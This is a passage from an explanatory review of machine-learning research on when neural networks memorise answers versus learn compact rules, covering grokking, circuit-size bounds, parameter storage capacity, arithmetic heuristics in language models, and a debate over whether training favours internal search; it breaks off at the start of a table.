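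Boursier and colleagues review the evidence and find that whether grokking occurs without weight decay depends on the type of task. In classification, the loss never quite reaches zero, so the gradients keep changing the weights after every answer is right, and they push some networks towards solutions with high scores for a given weight norm. This can cause grokking, but it tends to come later and less sharply than with weight decay. In regression, where the outputs are real numbers and the loss can reach zero, Boursier and colleagues know of no case without weight decay. The "slingshot", a sudden spike in the loss that Thilak and co-authors linked to grokking in 2022, may also substitute for weight decay.

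Other ways of restraining a network have mixed effects. With dropout, which switches off units at random during training, Nanda and colleagues saw grokking in all three runs at rates of both 20% and 50%. With a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, they did not see it at any of the three strengths they tried. This fits poorly with the small-circuit argument, because such a penalty is better than ordinary weight decay at making weights exactly zero, and Jacot's norm is itself a weighted sum of absolute values. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the penalty concentrates computation in a few units, whereas the trigonometric rule needs many. Three strengths are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that different penalties can lead to different solutions.

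Researchers can also induce or eliminate grokking by controlling the norm of the starting weights, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research. Ziming Liu and co-authors used large starting weights, small datasets and weight decay to produce grokking in image classification and sentiment analysis. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) recounts that researchers soon found grokking in other kinds of network besides transformers, though some had at first suspected it was peculiar to transformers.

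### Clocks and pizzas

A network can learn more than one rule even for modular addition. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found "Clock" and describes another, "Pizza". Both algorithms place the numbers on a circle but combine them differently. Networks built much like Nanda and colleagues' tended to learn Pizza, and some learned more complicated methods. Small changes in a network's width or the strength of its attention (the mechanism that moves information between positions in the input) could abruptly change which of the two algorithms it learned.

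So the task alone doesn't determine which rule replaces the table. If there is a unique smallest circuit for modular addition, at least some of these networks did not find it. Networks also often ran several imperfect copies of Pizza in parallel. These copies may be useful even though they look unsystematised, just as Nanda and colleagues' network needed several frequencies to separate the right answer from others that scored almost as high. Training with dropout seems to increase redundancy. On sums modulo 113, the networks trained with weight decay used two to five frequencies, while those trained with dropout used five to nine, perhaps because a network that loses random units needs backups.

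### From modular addition to language models

Modular addition is an unusually favourable case. An exact rule covers every example, and the table and the rule differ greatly in efficiency and speed of learning, with no intermediate circuits. Varma and colleagues believe the sudden jump in performance depends on that gap. A language model has to handle spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and they expect the circuits for these tasks to vary widely in efficiency and speed of learning. Better circuits could then replace worse ones at many different times, without a visible jump in overall performance.

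Grokking also requires a network to see the same limited data repeatedly. When Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer on five-digit addition with new random sums at every step, its performance on training and test examples improved together. When they restricted it to 700 sums, it memorised them first and generalised later. Developers typically use most of their pretraining text only once or a few times, which is closer to training on new sums at every step. A language model can therefore learn a general rule without first memorising a complete table of answers.

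Some evidence comes from models closer to practical ones. Olsson and co-authors found in 2022 that language models abruptly form induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict that what followed it will come again. Singh and co-authors later found that transformers can lose this ability to learn from their input and instead rely on answers stored in their weights, but that the ability stays strong under weight decay. Varma and co-authors suggest that circuit efficiency also explains this result, though they did not test this.

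*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) looks for the shift from memorisation to generalisation in language-model pretraining. Restricted and excluded loss are harder to apply there than in modular addition, because they require an exact description of the final rule and nobody has one for most of what a language model does. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, grokking was still the setting in which researchers had demonstrated such measures most completely as of 2026. The evidence from small networks therefore makes it plausible that rules replace memorised tables in large models too, but it doesn't show how much of a large model this affects.

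The formula for the critical amount of data, D_crit, suggests that whether and when a network switches from stored answers to a rule depends on the pattern. A pretraining corpus may contain trillions of words, but only the examples that a rule covers count toward its D_crit. A rule for regular verbs would pass that point very early, while a rule for a rare construction might never reach it. No amount of data would produce a switch for a fact that follows no rule, such as a stranger's telephone number.

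## When storing the answer is the smaller solution

Even when a task follows a rule, the smallest circuit often stores the rule's results instead of computing them. The commenter on Ngo's essay was therefore right to expect some precomputation in a minimal circuit. The amount depends on how many different inputs the stored answers have to cover and how much computation they save.

### Constants cost no gates

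Suppose a circuit has to compute whether a 20-bit number is greater than the 50,000th prime. A short program could count primes until it reached the 50,000th, then compare the input with it. But the prime is the same for every input, so it can be built into the circuit instead of computed. It is 611,953, or 10010101011001110001 in binary, and 18 gates are enough to compare any input with it.

The circuit works through the bits from right to left and keeps a running answer to whether the input is greater than the prime on the bits covered so far. Where the prime has a 0, the new answer is the input bit OR the old answer. Where the prime has a 1, it is the input bit AND the old answer. The two rightmost positions need no gates, and the other 18 need one each. The pattern of ANDs and ORs encodes the prime, so the circuit doesn't store it separately.

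If a gate gives the same output for every input, we can replace it with that constant. The gates it feeds then simplify too, because "x AND 1" is just x and "x AND 0" is 0. Each replacement makes the circuit smaller, so a smallest circuit never has gates that compute a constant, however hard that constant was to find.

### Most functions are little better than tables

Functions with no pattern are at the other extreme. In 1949, Shannon proved that the hardest functions of n bits need between about 2^n/n and four times that many gates. Oleg Lupanov closed most of this gap in 1958 (Frandsen and Miltersen, 2005, *Reviewing Bounds on the Circuit Size of the Hardest Functions*). His upper bound applies to every function (Beame and Sabharwal, 2004, lecture notes). For 20 bits, 2^n/n is about 52,000 gates.

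The division by n comes from the information needed to describe the wiring. Frandsen and Miltersen turn a circuit into a list of instructions and count the bits. For circuits of about this size, each gate takes at most 22 bits, most of which specify where its inputs come from. The table for a function of 20 bits contains 1,048,576 bits, so almost every such function needs more than 47,000 gates. This limit is sharper than the 30,000 from Jacot's count, and it allows every kind of two-input gate.

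Lupanov's construction shows how close a table can get to this limit. For 20 bits, it can work like this:

1. Write the function as a grid with 128 rows, one for each setting of the first seven bits, and 8,192 columns, one for each setting of the other 13.
2. Cut the grid into 16 bands of eight rows. Within a band, each column is a pattern of eight bits. Only 256 such patterns exist, so most of the 8,192 columns are repeats.
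3. For each band and pattern, build one wire that is 1 if the input's column has that pattern there, and another that is 1 if the input's row is in the band and the pattern has a 1 in that row.
4. Join each pair of wires with an AND gate, and combine all the results with OR gates.

For a function of 20 bits, Lupanov's circuit takes 160,000 gates by Frandsen and Miltersen's counts. The selection method described earlier takes 394,000, and a table that checks each row separately takes 10.5 million. The hardest function of 20 bits therefore needs between 47,000 and 160,000 gates, and the relative gap between these bounds shrinks as n grows. Lupanov's circuit is still a table, but it shares its repeated parts, and for most functions no circuit is much smaller.

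### Advice

A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so a task with inputs of any length needs a family of circuits, one for each length. Circuit complexity doesn't require a single program to be able to produce the whole family, so each circuit can contain information that would be hard, or even impossible, to compute. Theorists call such families non-uniform. An equivalent model is a program that receives, along with its input, an advice string that depends only on the input's length.

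Suppose we number all computer programs and ask, for any input of n bits, whether program number n ever stops. No algorithm can answer this for every n. But the answer is the same for every input of n bits, so a circuit for that length can output it without any gates. Small circuits therefore exist for some problems that no program can solve, as Beame and Sabharwal note, although nobody could find all the bits needed to build them.

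Advice can also replace randomness. For any efficient randomised algorithm with a small chance of error, and for each input length, there is a fixed list of choices that works on every input in place of the random ones, and a circuit can store that list. Jacot's proof about averages similarly replaced random samples with one fixed choice.

A trained network resembles a program with advice, because training does an enormous amount of computation once and stores the results in the weights for every later input. Weight decay penalises a weight according to its size, regardless of how much computation went into finding it.

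### A break-even rule

Most useful precomputation lies between a constant and a full table. Suppose that part of a circuit has to turn k bits into m bits, and that working out the answer takes C gates. With Lupanov's construction for each output bit, a table takes about m · 2^k / k gates. Storing the answers is therefore smaller if

m · 2^k / k < C

This is only a rough rule, since the known constructions are a few times larger than the formula when k is small.

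In the earlier example, a 500-gate rule changes a 64-bit state and has to run 1,024 times, which takes 512,000 gates. If only ten bits of the starting state ever vary, there are at most 1,024 possible final states, and a plain table without Lupanov's sharing can hold them in about 35,000 gates. The plain table is smaller than the repeated rule for up to 13 varying bits, and with sharing, the formula puts the limit at 17. Running the rule a thousand times longer would raise the limit by only about ten bits, because every extra input bit doubles the table.

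The shortest program computes the answer, even though the smallest circuit stores it. With ten varying bits, writing down the table takes 65,536 bits, while describing the 500-gate rule takes roughly 10,000, plus a few for the number of repetitions. Computing the answer also has the lower Kt here.

For networks, the amount of training data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. A model p has a fixed cost L(p), the bits needed to describe it, and a cost d(p) for each example, the extra bits needed because its predictions are imperfect. An ideal learner switches from a simple model A to a more complex model B when the number of examples passes

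N = (L(B) − L(A)) / (d(A) − d(B))

If B contains a stored list that takes 10,000 extra bits and saves a tenth of a bit per example, the savings equal the extra bits after 100,000 examples.

One of their test tasks used coloured images of handwritten digits, each with a small watermark. A network could do well using only the digit's shape, but it could do better if it memorised the set of watermarks. Their theory predicts that a network should memorise them only with enough data, and they report that the networks chose features in the predicted order. The list of watermarks has a fixed length, so more data favours storing it. In modular addition, more data favoured the rule instead, because every new example made the table longer.

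### Facts with no shorter description

Some answers don't follow from anything else a network has learned. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the founding years of little-known institutions as one example. General knowledge might narrow the year to about 500 possibilities, but identifying the right one still takes about nine bits.

*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) adapts Shannon's counting argument to networks. With W weights of b bits each, a network has at most 2^(bW) settings. There are V^F ways to assign one of V values to each of F facts, so a type of network that can store any such assignment must satisfy

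b · W ≥ F · log₂ V

Storing a million founding years, each with 500 possible values, takes about nine million bits, or 560,000 16-bit weights. Trained networks need several times as many weights.

| Source | Data | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | The same, each fact seen 100 times | 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings, 16-bit weights | 3.5 on average |
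| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.8 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, 1,560 or more of them | 2.0 to 2.2 |

The oldest figures come from Allen-Zhu and Li (2024). *Physics of Language Models* estimates that a model with seven billion parameters (weights and other adjustable constants) could hold 14 billion bits, or two per parameter, which is more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. Rounding the weights to eight bits after training did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to four bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. When irrelevant text outnumbered useful text by seven to one, capacity for facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20.

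In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings so that there was no pattern to learn. Increasing the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter, so most of the added bits were not used for storage. The figure in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) may be low partly because its method did not look for the point in training when storage peaked.

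*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest measurements, in which capacity levelled off at slightly over two bits per parameter. The networks were small one-layer transformers trained on random facts, each linking two named things by a relation. The number of facts a network could hold grew exponentially with its width, which seems to beat the counting bound only if the table of values that represent names is left out of the parameter count. Each new name added a row to this table, which contained 99% of the parameters for the largest dataset, 49,920 facts.

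Kajitsuka and Sato proved, in a theorem that Basareh and colleagues cite, that a transformer can store N facts with even fewer parameters, only about √N. By the counting bound, however, each parameter would need about √N bits of precision. Musat excluded such constructions by fixing the precision in advance.

These capacities are small compared with the training data. Morris and colleagues mention a model with eight billion parameters trained on about seven terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly 1/2,000 of the size of that text. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the room left for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller, because regularisation discourages memorising and structured knowledge uses much of the capacity.

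Li presents some evidence that newer models are still subject to this limit. He asked models 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity. Across 100 open-weight models with known release dates, newer ones scored no better for their size than older ones, within the margin of error. But performance on standard benchmarks has improved quickly. According to Li, a seven-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023. So procedures seem to compress well while obscure facts don't, as the break-even rule suggests. Li is a single researcher at a company, and differences in training data could hide a small trend.

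In one of Basareh and colleagues' datasets, some facts followed from others because a third relation combined the first two, just as a parent's mother is a grandmother. With 360 or more facts, the networks needed less width for this dataset than for random facts, but only when Basareh and colleagues tuned weight decay and the learning-rate schedule as well as the learning rate and batch size. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the structured facts took as much width as the random ones. The choice of training settings alone can therefore keep a network from exploiting redundancy in its data.

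### Removing what a network has memorised

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) suppressed memorised text in a language model and tested which abilities got worse. Their method uses curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends when the weights move in a given direction.

A direction that helps with many different inputs has fairly high curvature for all of them, and so a high average. A direction that serves one memorised passage has high curvature for that passage and almost none for the rest, so its average is low. Merullo and colleagues removed the directions with the lowest average curvature from three layers of OLMo-2, an open model with seven billion parameters. (This doesn't contradict the idea that simple solutions lie in flat regions, which concerns the whole solution instead of its separate parts.)

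Before the edit, the model could recite nearly all of a set of memorised passages from its training data. Afterwards it recited 3.4% of them exactly. On other tasks it kept the following shares of its original accuracy:

| Task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
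| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% on the names of companies' chief executives but hardly changed on more common facts, such as a country's largest city. Common facts may rely on directions that many inputs share.

The result for arithmetic is more surprising, because addition has a small rule. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised individual sums, or that it may calculate them using precise directions that few other tasks need. Removing either would have the same effect, so the experiment doesn't show that the model adds by looking up a table. It does suggest that the model's machinery is more specialised for arithmetic than for logic.

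An experiment on image models shows more clearly how a network can store answers alongside a rule. Merullo and colleagues gave 10% of the training images random labels, which a model could only memorise. Before the edit, the model gave the memorised label for 82% of these images. Afterwards, it gave the memorised label for 3.5% and the true label for 67%. Its accuracy on new images also rose from 67% to about 72%. The model had evidently learned a rule that gave the true label for many of the mislabelled images, and had stored their random labels as exceptions. It needed these exceptions to fit the training data.

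### Too few layers for the steps

Limited depth can also force a network to store results. A feedforward network with 30 layers can't carry out 100 steps in sequence if each step needs its own layer. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) studied how networks can get round this limit. An automaton is a machine with a few internal states that changes state as it reads each symbol. A shortcut is a network that gives the same answers as the automaton with far fewer layers than the automaton has steps.

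Suppose an automaton reads 100 symbols, each 0 or 1. A network would have to store 2^100 results to memorise the answer for every sequence. It could instead use ten layers that each handle ten symbols, which requires storing results for the 2^10 = 1,024 possible stretches of ten. The second method is a compromise between computing and storing, and its table still grows exponentially with the length of a stretch.

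A better shortcut uses the structure of the automaton. Each symbol can be represented by a table that gives the next state for every current state, so an automaton with five states needs only five entries per table. Combining the tables of two neighbouring symbols gives one table for the pair, and seven rounds of pairing cover all 100 symbols. The tournament method for parity works this way, with two states. For automata that can be built from modular addition and memory that the input can reset, a fixed number of layers is enough for inputs of any length.

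Later work suggests that depth matters less for storing answers than for computing them. In 2024, Chen and Zou found that one attention layer could memorise synthetic sequences, but reasoning and generalisation took two or three. Basareh and colleagues held the width of a network fixed and added up to 16 layers. The number of facts it could store grew more slowly than the number of layers. The deeper networks used most of the training time available, so longer training might have raised their capacity.

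### Chess without a search

A chess program can find a good move by searching through possible moves and replies. DeepMind's AlphaZero searches tens of thousands of positions for each move. It also contains a network that learned to suggest moves directly by imitating the results of the search.

In 2024, Anian Ruoss and co-authors at Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to play chess without a search program. It learned from about 15 billion move evaluations from Stockfish, a strong engine that does search, so most of the searching took place before the network played. The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level.

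The network can't be a complete table. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about a billion bits, or less than a tenth of a bit for each judgement in its training data. It must have learned patterns that cover many positions. These patterns may include some calculation of future moves.

Erik Jenner and co-authors found evidence for this the same year, in the network of another engine, Leela Chess Zero. Changing the network's internal values for the square of a likely future move had an unusually large effect on its choice of move. A simple probe trained to read those internal values could also predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions with a clear best line. The network therefore looks ahead to some extent within a single pass through its layers, though following one line for a few moves is far more limited than comparing thousands of positions.

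### Does training favour search?

Some alignment researchers expected small solutions to contain search. The 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization* argued that training favours compact solutions, and that a search procedure with a simple objective is a compact way to produce complicated behaviour. A network that could work out what to do wouldn't have to store an answer for every situation.

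Ivan Vendrov disputes this in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022). By search he means evaluating candidates and returning the best. He agrees that search often gives the shortest program, but says this is only because program length ignores running time. A network can do only a fixed amount of computation, such as 50 sequential steps of 100 million multiplications each. Computation used to evaluate candidates can't be used for a better direct policy, so he expects gradient descent to find something more like a diffuse bundle of heuristics.

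The break-even rule supports him. If evaluating a candidate takes 1,000 gates, a program can compare 10,000 candidates by running one copy of the evaluator in a loop. A circuit without loops needs a separate copy for each candidate, or about ten million gates in total. A stored rule of thumb may do nearly as well with a few thousand gates. Such rules could replace the goal if the network stored only the actions that the goal recommends.

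Vendrov allows for exceptions, such as randomly generated mazes, where search might do better because there are few regularities for heuristics to use. His argument also doesn't rule out control systems like a thermostat, which compares the temperature with a target and acts on the difference without considering alternatives.

John Wentworth replied that Vendrov's definition of search was too narrow. In *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), he defines search as any process that takes a goal from a wide class and returns a plan. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store first finds a free slot in a tight calendar, then picks a shop near wherever they will be, rather than listing thousands of possible trips. Ignoring most of the constraints at first gives a simpler problem, whose solution guides the search for a full plan. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance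 to the exit, which helps in choosing which paths to try first.

Such heuristics depend much more on the environment than on the goal, so a network can reuse them for different goals. Wentworth adds that a search can store the solutions to common subproblems, so precomputation and search can work together. He also argues that compactness favours a search that accepts any goal, because planning a route from Los Angeles to Seattle involves smaller problems of the same kind, such as getting to Sacramento, and one procedure can handle them all. A commenter, Thane Ruthenis, pointed out that an agent that keeps meeting new situations can't have memorised the right responses, which is a more direct pressure towards search.

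Vendrov conceded that general methods for producing heuristics were a strong reason to expect efficient kinds of search. But he thought the argument from reusing one procedure applied only to recurrent networks, not to transformers. He still rejected the argument from compactness, because weight decay favours a low weight norm rather than a short description.

Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, suspected that the two were nearly equivalent, and Vendrov said that this would matter a lot to his view. Musat's theorem is a version of the equivalence, but only for looped transformers. Jacot's theorems apply to networks that run each layer once and are about gates instead. A long search takes many gates, so on both points the answer depends on whether the network can loop.

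Vendrov also argued in 2022 that if short descriptions dominated, developers should be able to compress models like GPT-3 by a factor of ten to 100, but in practice they had managed a factor of about two. The tenfold reduction that Li cites weakens this objection, though it came from better training as well as compression and doesn't extend to obscure facts.

The disagreement is also partly about what "search" means. A later post, *Searching for Search*, concedes that researchers can name clear examples of search but don't know what defines it in general. However it is defined, Vendrov's fixed-budget argument applies to a single pass through a network, but language models that write out their intermediate steps can compare many candidates without a separate copy of the evaluator for each.

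## When disorderly structure survives although a smaller circuit exists

Storing answers is sometimes the smallest solution, but researchers have also found networks that use many overlapping rules for a task that one compact rule could handle. Most of this evidence dates from 2024 and 2025 and comes from models that newer ones have since replaced. It still matters because the small-circuit argument is about training in general, and because some of these networks trained for a very long time.

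### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

A circuit of 85 gates can add any two numbers below 1,024 by working through their ten binary digits from right to left and carrying, as people do on paper. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for a general method like this in four language models, the largest being a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They instead found what they call a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each recognise some pattern in the numbers and favour the answers that fit it.

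Their prompts were short, such as "226 − 68 =", and they analysed only sums that the model got right. To find the components responsible, they ran the model on one sum, replaced a single component's output with its output for a different sum, and measured how much the answer changed. In the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, the components that raised the score of the right answer were in the second half of the layers. About 200 units (1.5%) in each of those layers were enough for any one of the four basic operations.

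One of these units was active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the answers in that range. Others responded to features of a single number, such as whether it was even. An automated procedure matched 91% of the units to a rule like these. No rule gives the answer by itself, but a few together can. For example, if one rule favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours answers that end in 8, and a third favours answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, only 158 satisfies all three.

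To check that the model relied on these rules, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the units for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on sums to which that type of rule applied, and fell less on other sums. The remaining accuracy came partly from other rules that applied to the same sum.

They also followed the rules through the training of Pythia, an open model whose developers published snapshots of its weights. The earliest snapshot that was good at arithmetic, at 23,000 steps, already depended on such rules, and so did the final one, at 143,000 steps. Some rules faded during training, but those that lasted to the end accounted for an average of 79% of the rules' total contribution in each snapshot. Switching off 25 relevant units per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero in every snapshot, so the model had no other working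 method to fall back on. In modular addition, by contrast, a general rule had replaced the memorised table.

The bag of rules also makes mistakes that an adder would not. On average, more rules applied to the sums the model got wrong than to the sums it got right, but together those rules gave less support to the correct answer.

Each operation uses about 3,200 of these units, far more than the number of gates in the adder. But the comparison is loose, because Llama 3 reads a number like 226 as a single symbol and would have to split it into digits before it could carry. Nikankin and colleagues note that models reading one digit at a time might learn a different method. They also defined the types of rule by looking for patterns that people can recognise, which may have influenced what they found.

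### A second copy of the facts

Some duplication is necessary. Suppose a network has learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. To output the year Barack's wife was born, it has to combine the two facts. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested this with made-up facts. They gave each of 2,000 entities 20 random facts, 40,000 in total, and trained an eight-layer transformer on all of them. The training data also included many two-step facts, but none that involved a reserved 5% of the single facts.

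The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Until then, its accuracy on new, ordinary two-step facts never exceeded 9.2%. After roughly 50 times as many steps, that accuracy was almost perfect, so the network had grokked. But its accuracy on two-step facts made from the reserved 5% stayed at zero through two million steps.

Wang and colleagues found the reason by tracing the computation. The lower layers look up Barack's wife, and the upper layers look up her year of birth. The layers have separate weights, so the upper ones need their own copy of every fact they use. A reserved fact never served as the second step during training, so copying it into the upper layers would have added to the weights without lowering the loss.

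The result was different on a comparison task, such as learning which of two people is older. Wang and colleagues reserved 10% of the single facts, and this time the grokked network also got those right. A transformer applies each layer to every position in its input, so the lower layers could look up both ages at once from a single copy of the facts.

The second copy in the composition task is therefore not redundant. A Boolean circuit would also need new gates for the second lookup. Leaving the reserved facts out of that copy makes the network smaller but less systematic. This counts against the third premise of the small-circuit argument, that small circuits are systematic, because the smallest circuit for the training data lacked the reserved facts in its second copy.

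When Wang and colleagues made layers share their weights, the network did better on the reserved facts. Writing out the intermediate answer should help in a similar way, because once "Michelle" is part of the input, the lower layers can look up her year of birth in the first copy.

The experiment also refines the idea that grokking requires a critical amount of data. With 7.2 two-step facts in training for every single fact, memorising everything means storing 8.2 items per single fact, while the two-step rule needs at most two copies of each single fact. Adding more entities in the same proportions increases both storage requirements by the same factor, and it did not change how soon the network generalised relative to fitting its data. Raising the ratio of two-step to single facts made the network generalise sooner. At a ratio of 18, it reached 96.7% accuracy on new two-step facts before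 it had finished fitting the training data.

### The same picture from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same skull. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs the pixel's colour, so the finished picture shows everything the network can do. Plotting the value of any unit inside the network at every pixel also produces a picture, so researchers can see each stage of the computation, which nobody can do for a language model.

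One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing favourites from 15 at a time. The software randomly changed the weights of the chosen networks and occasionally added units. Visitors had no fixed target and followed whatever looked interesting. To make the other network, Kumar and colleagues rearranged the bred network into layers, gave it new random weights and trained it with SGD to reproduce the skull pixel by pixel.

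The skull is nearly symmetrical. In the bred network, the symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and the units produce only 24 different patterns, some of which correspond to the eyes, the nose or the mouth. In the trained network, the symmetry appears only in the output, and the earlier layers contain a patchwork of many more patterns. Changing one weight in the bred network can open the mouth or make the skull wink while leaving the rest intact. In the trained network, changing one weight distorts the picture in ways that make no visual sense. Two other pictures gave similar results.

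Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure fractured, because it handles a single idea in several separate pieces, and entangled, because parts that should be independent affect one another. The disorder remained when they looked at the main patterns of variation across units and when they changed many weights at once in random directions. They ran these checks because combinations of units might have looked orderly even if single units didn't.

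The evidence is strong that, for this tiny task, training can produce the right outputs in a needlessly complicated way. However, people like symmetry, so Picbreeder's visitors probably helped to select for it. An orderly circuit also isn't always a small one. Kumar and colleagues point out that the most compressed version of the skull might have no separate control for the jaw.

Kumar and colleagues' evidence about language models is weaker, because it comes mostly from mistakes in a few attempts. When they asked GPT-3 for the total of 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. For 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. One general way of counting may have replaced several special ones, or the special ones may have come to cover more cases. They also cite a 2025 finding by Lindsey and co-authors that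 a Claude model added 36 and 59 partly by using a rule of thumb for numbers near 40 and 50.

### Orbits without gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later derived these ellipses from laws of motion and gravity, which also explain much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits learns anything like Newton's laws.

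They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It went through the data 25 times, with weight decay, and learned to predict positions in new systems almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's formula is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. For five random samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, all of them wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), in which distance plays no part. When they gave a simple prediction method the true masses and positions, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

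Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned piecemeal heuristics. The extra training included two force values from every test system, which gave the network information about the masses. This counts against the objection that a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the network could not have worked out the mass from positions alone. The researchers also trained a network on pairs of bodies with masses in the same range, and its answers fitted another incorrect formula, m₁/eʳ.

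The experiment doesn't show that the network was larger than it needed to be for its original task. Predicting an orbit doesn't require calculating a force. The simulator that produced the data used Kepler's equation, and a small circuit could do the same.

Vafa and colleagues' work on the board game Othello suggests that networks often learn just enough for the task they are trained on. A network trained to predict moves almost always chose legal ones. Yet when it was then trained to reconstruct the board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. The original training still helped with related tasks. A transformer first trained to predict moves learned to tell which player had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights.

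They also tested three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on five simulated orbits. For each orbit, a model was given 450 positions and ten force values and had to fill in the remaining force values. The prompt did not identify these values as forces. Most of the results were poor, even though the models' training data certainly covered Newton's law. Five orbits per model is a small sample, and all three models date from 2025, so the test is weak evidence of what current models can do.

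### Why the disorder might last

*Training may stop too early.* The network took 50 times as long to grok composition as it took to fit the training data. Wang and colleagues' settings shrank each weight by about 0.001% per step, so an unused weight would take about 69,000 steps to halve, compared with about 700 in Nanda and colleagues' work on modular addition. The Pythia snapshots are some evidence against this explanation, because the heuristics grew stronger over 120,000 steps with no sign of a rule replacing them. But a half-formed rule that could not yet give answers would have been easy to miss.

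*The gradient may vanish.* Once the trained skull network matches every pixel, only weight decay or noise can push it to merge the two halves of the computation. A language model's total loss never reaches zero, because nobody can predict text exactly, but a pattern the model already predicts well contributes almost nothing to the gradient.

*Spare capacity may make duplicates cheap.* Weight decay does not always penalise them. Recall the quantity κ from Varma and colleagues' theorem: multiplying all of a circuit's weights by c multiplies its output by c^κ. To produce an output of size y, the sum of the squared weights has to grow as y^(2/κ). If two identical copies each supply half of the output, their combined cost relative to a single copy is

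2 · (1/2)^(2/κ) = 2^(1 − 2/κ)

For κ = 3, two copies incur a 26% larger weight-decay penalty than one, so weight decay favours a single copy. For κ = 2, the penalty is the same, and nothing pushes the network to merge them. For κ = 1.2, the penalty for two copies is 37% smaller than for one, so weight decay favours keeping both.

A network can also hold extra circuits without giving each one its own units. In computation in superposition, many small circuits share the same units, and each circuit is spread over many of them. The circuits interfere with one another, but only a little if few are active at once.

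In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) designed networks that work this way, with extra layers to correct the errors that build up. Up to logarithmic factors, a deep network d units wide can imitate a circuit d^1.5 gates wide. With 10,000 units per layer, that would be a million gates per layer.

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved limits on this kind of packing. For a broad class of tasks, a network that computes m features needs at least on the order of √(m log m) units and m log m parameters. Ignoring constants and using base-2 logarithms, a million features need at least about 4,500 units and 20 million parameters. A network can therefore have many more features than units, but not many more features than parameters. Rules that overlap but differ count as separate features,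 so they need few extra units but still need parameters of their own.

The evidence that spare capacity causes the disorder is mixed. Nikankin and colleagues found heuristics in both sizes of Llama 3. Larger versions of Wang and colleagues' network learned in fewer steps but behaved similarly. In the skull experiment, removing spare capacity worsened the result. Kumar and colleagues also tried SGD on the bred network's original wiring, which it had before they rearranged it into layers. SGD could not reproduce the picture at all, even though a compact solution existed for that wiring.

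*Rare inputs may have too little effect on training.* If a pattern occurs in one training example in a million, extending a general rule to cover it barely changes the average loss. The reserved facts in the composition task are the extreme case, because the network never had to use them for a second step during training. But a special rule for a rare pattern also gets little reinforcement, and weight decay would tend to erase it. So rarity is a better explanation for gaps in a general rule than for duplicate methods for something as common as addition.

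*The order of learning may matter.* Among the bred skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared long before anything that looked like a skull, and later pictures built on it. SGD fitted the target directly, much as the low-hanging fruit account would predict. Kumar and colleagues suggest that language models have a similar problem because they are trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time. A model might develop makeshift arithmetic for calculus before its general arithmetic is good enough to use.

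In 2011, Woolley and Stanley ran Picbreeder's algorithm without human visitors, giving it a fixed picture to match. The resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals. This suggests that aiming directly at a fixed target may cause the disorder, even without gradient descent.

These explanations are compatible, and several could be true of the same network. To separate them, researchers could change one thing at a time:

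| Possible cause | Experiment | Result if the cause is right |
|---|---|---|
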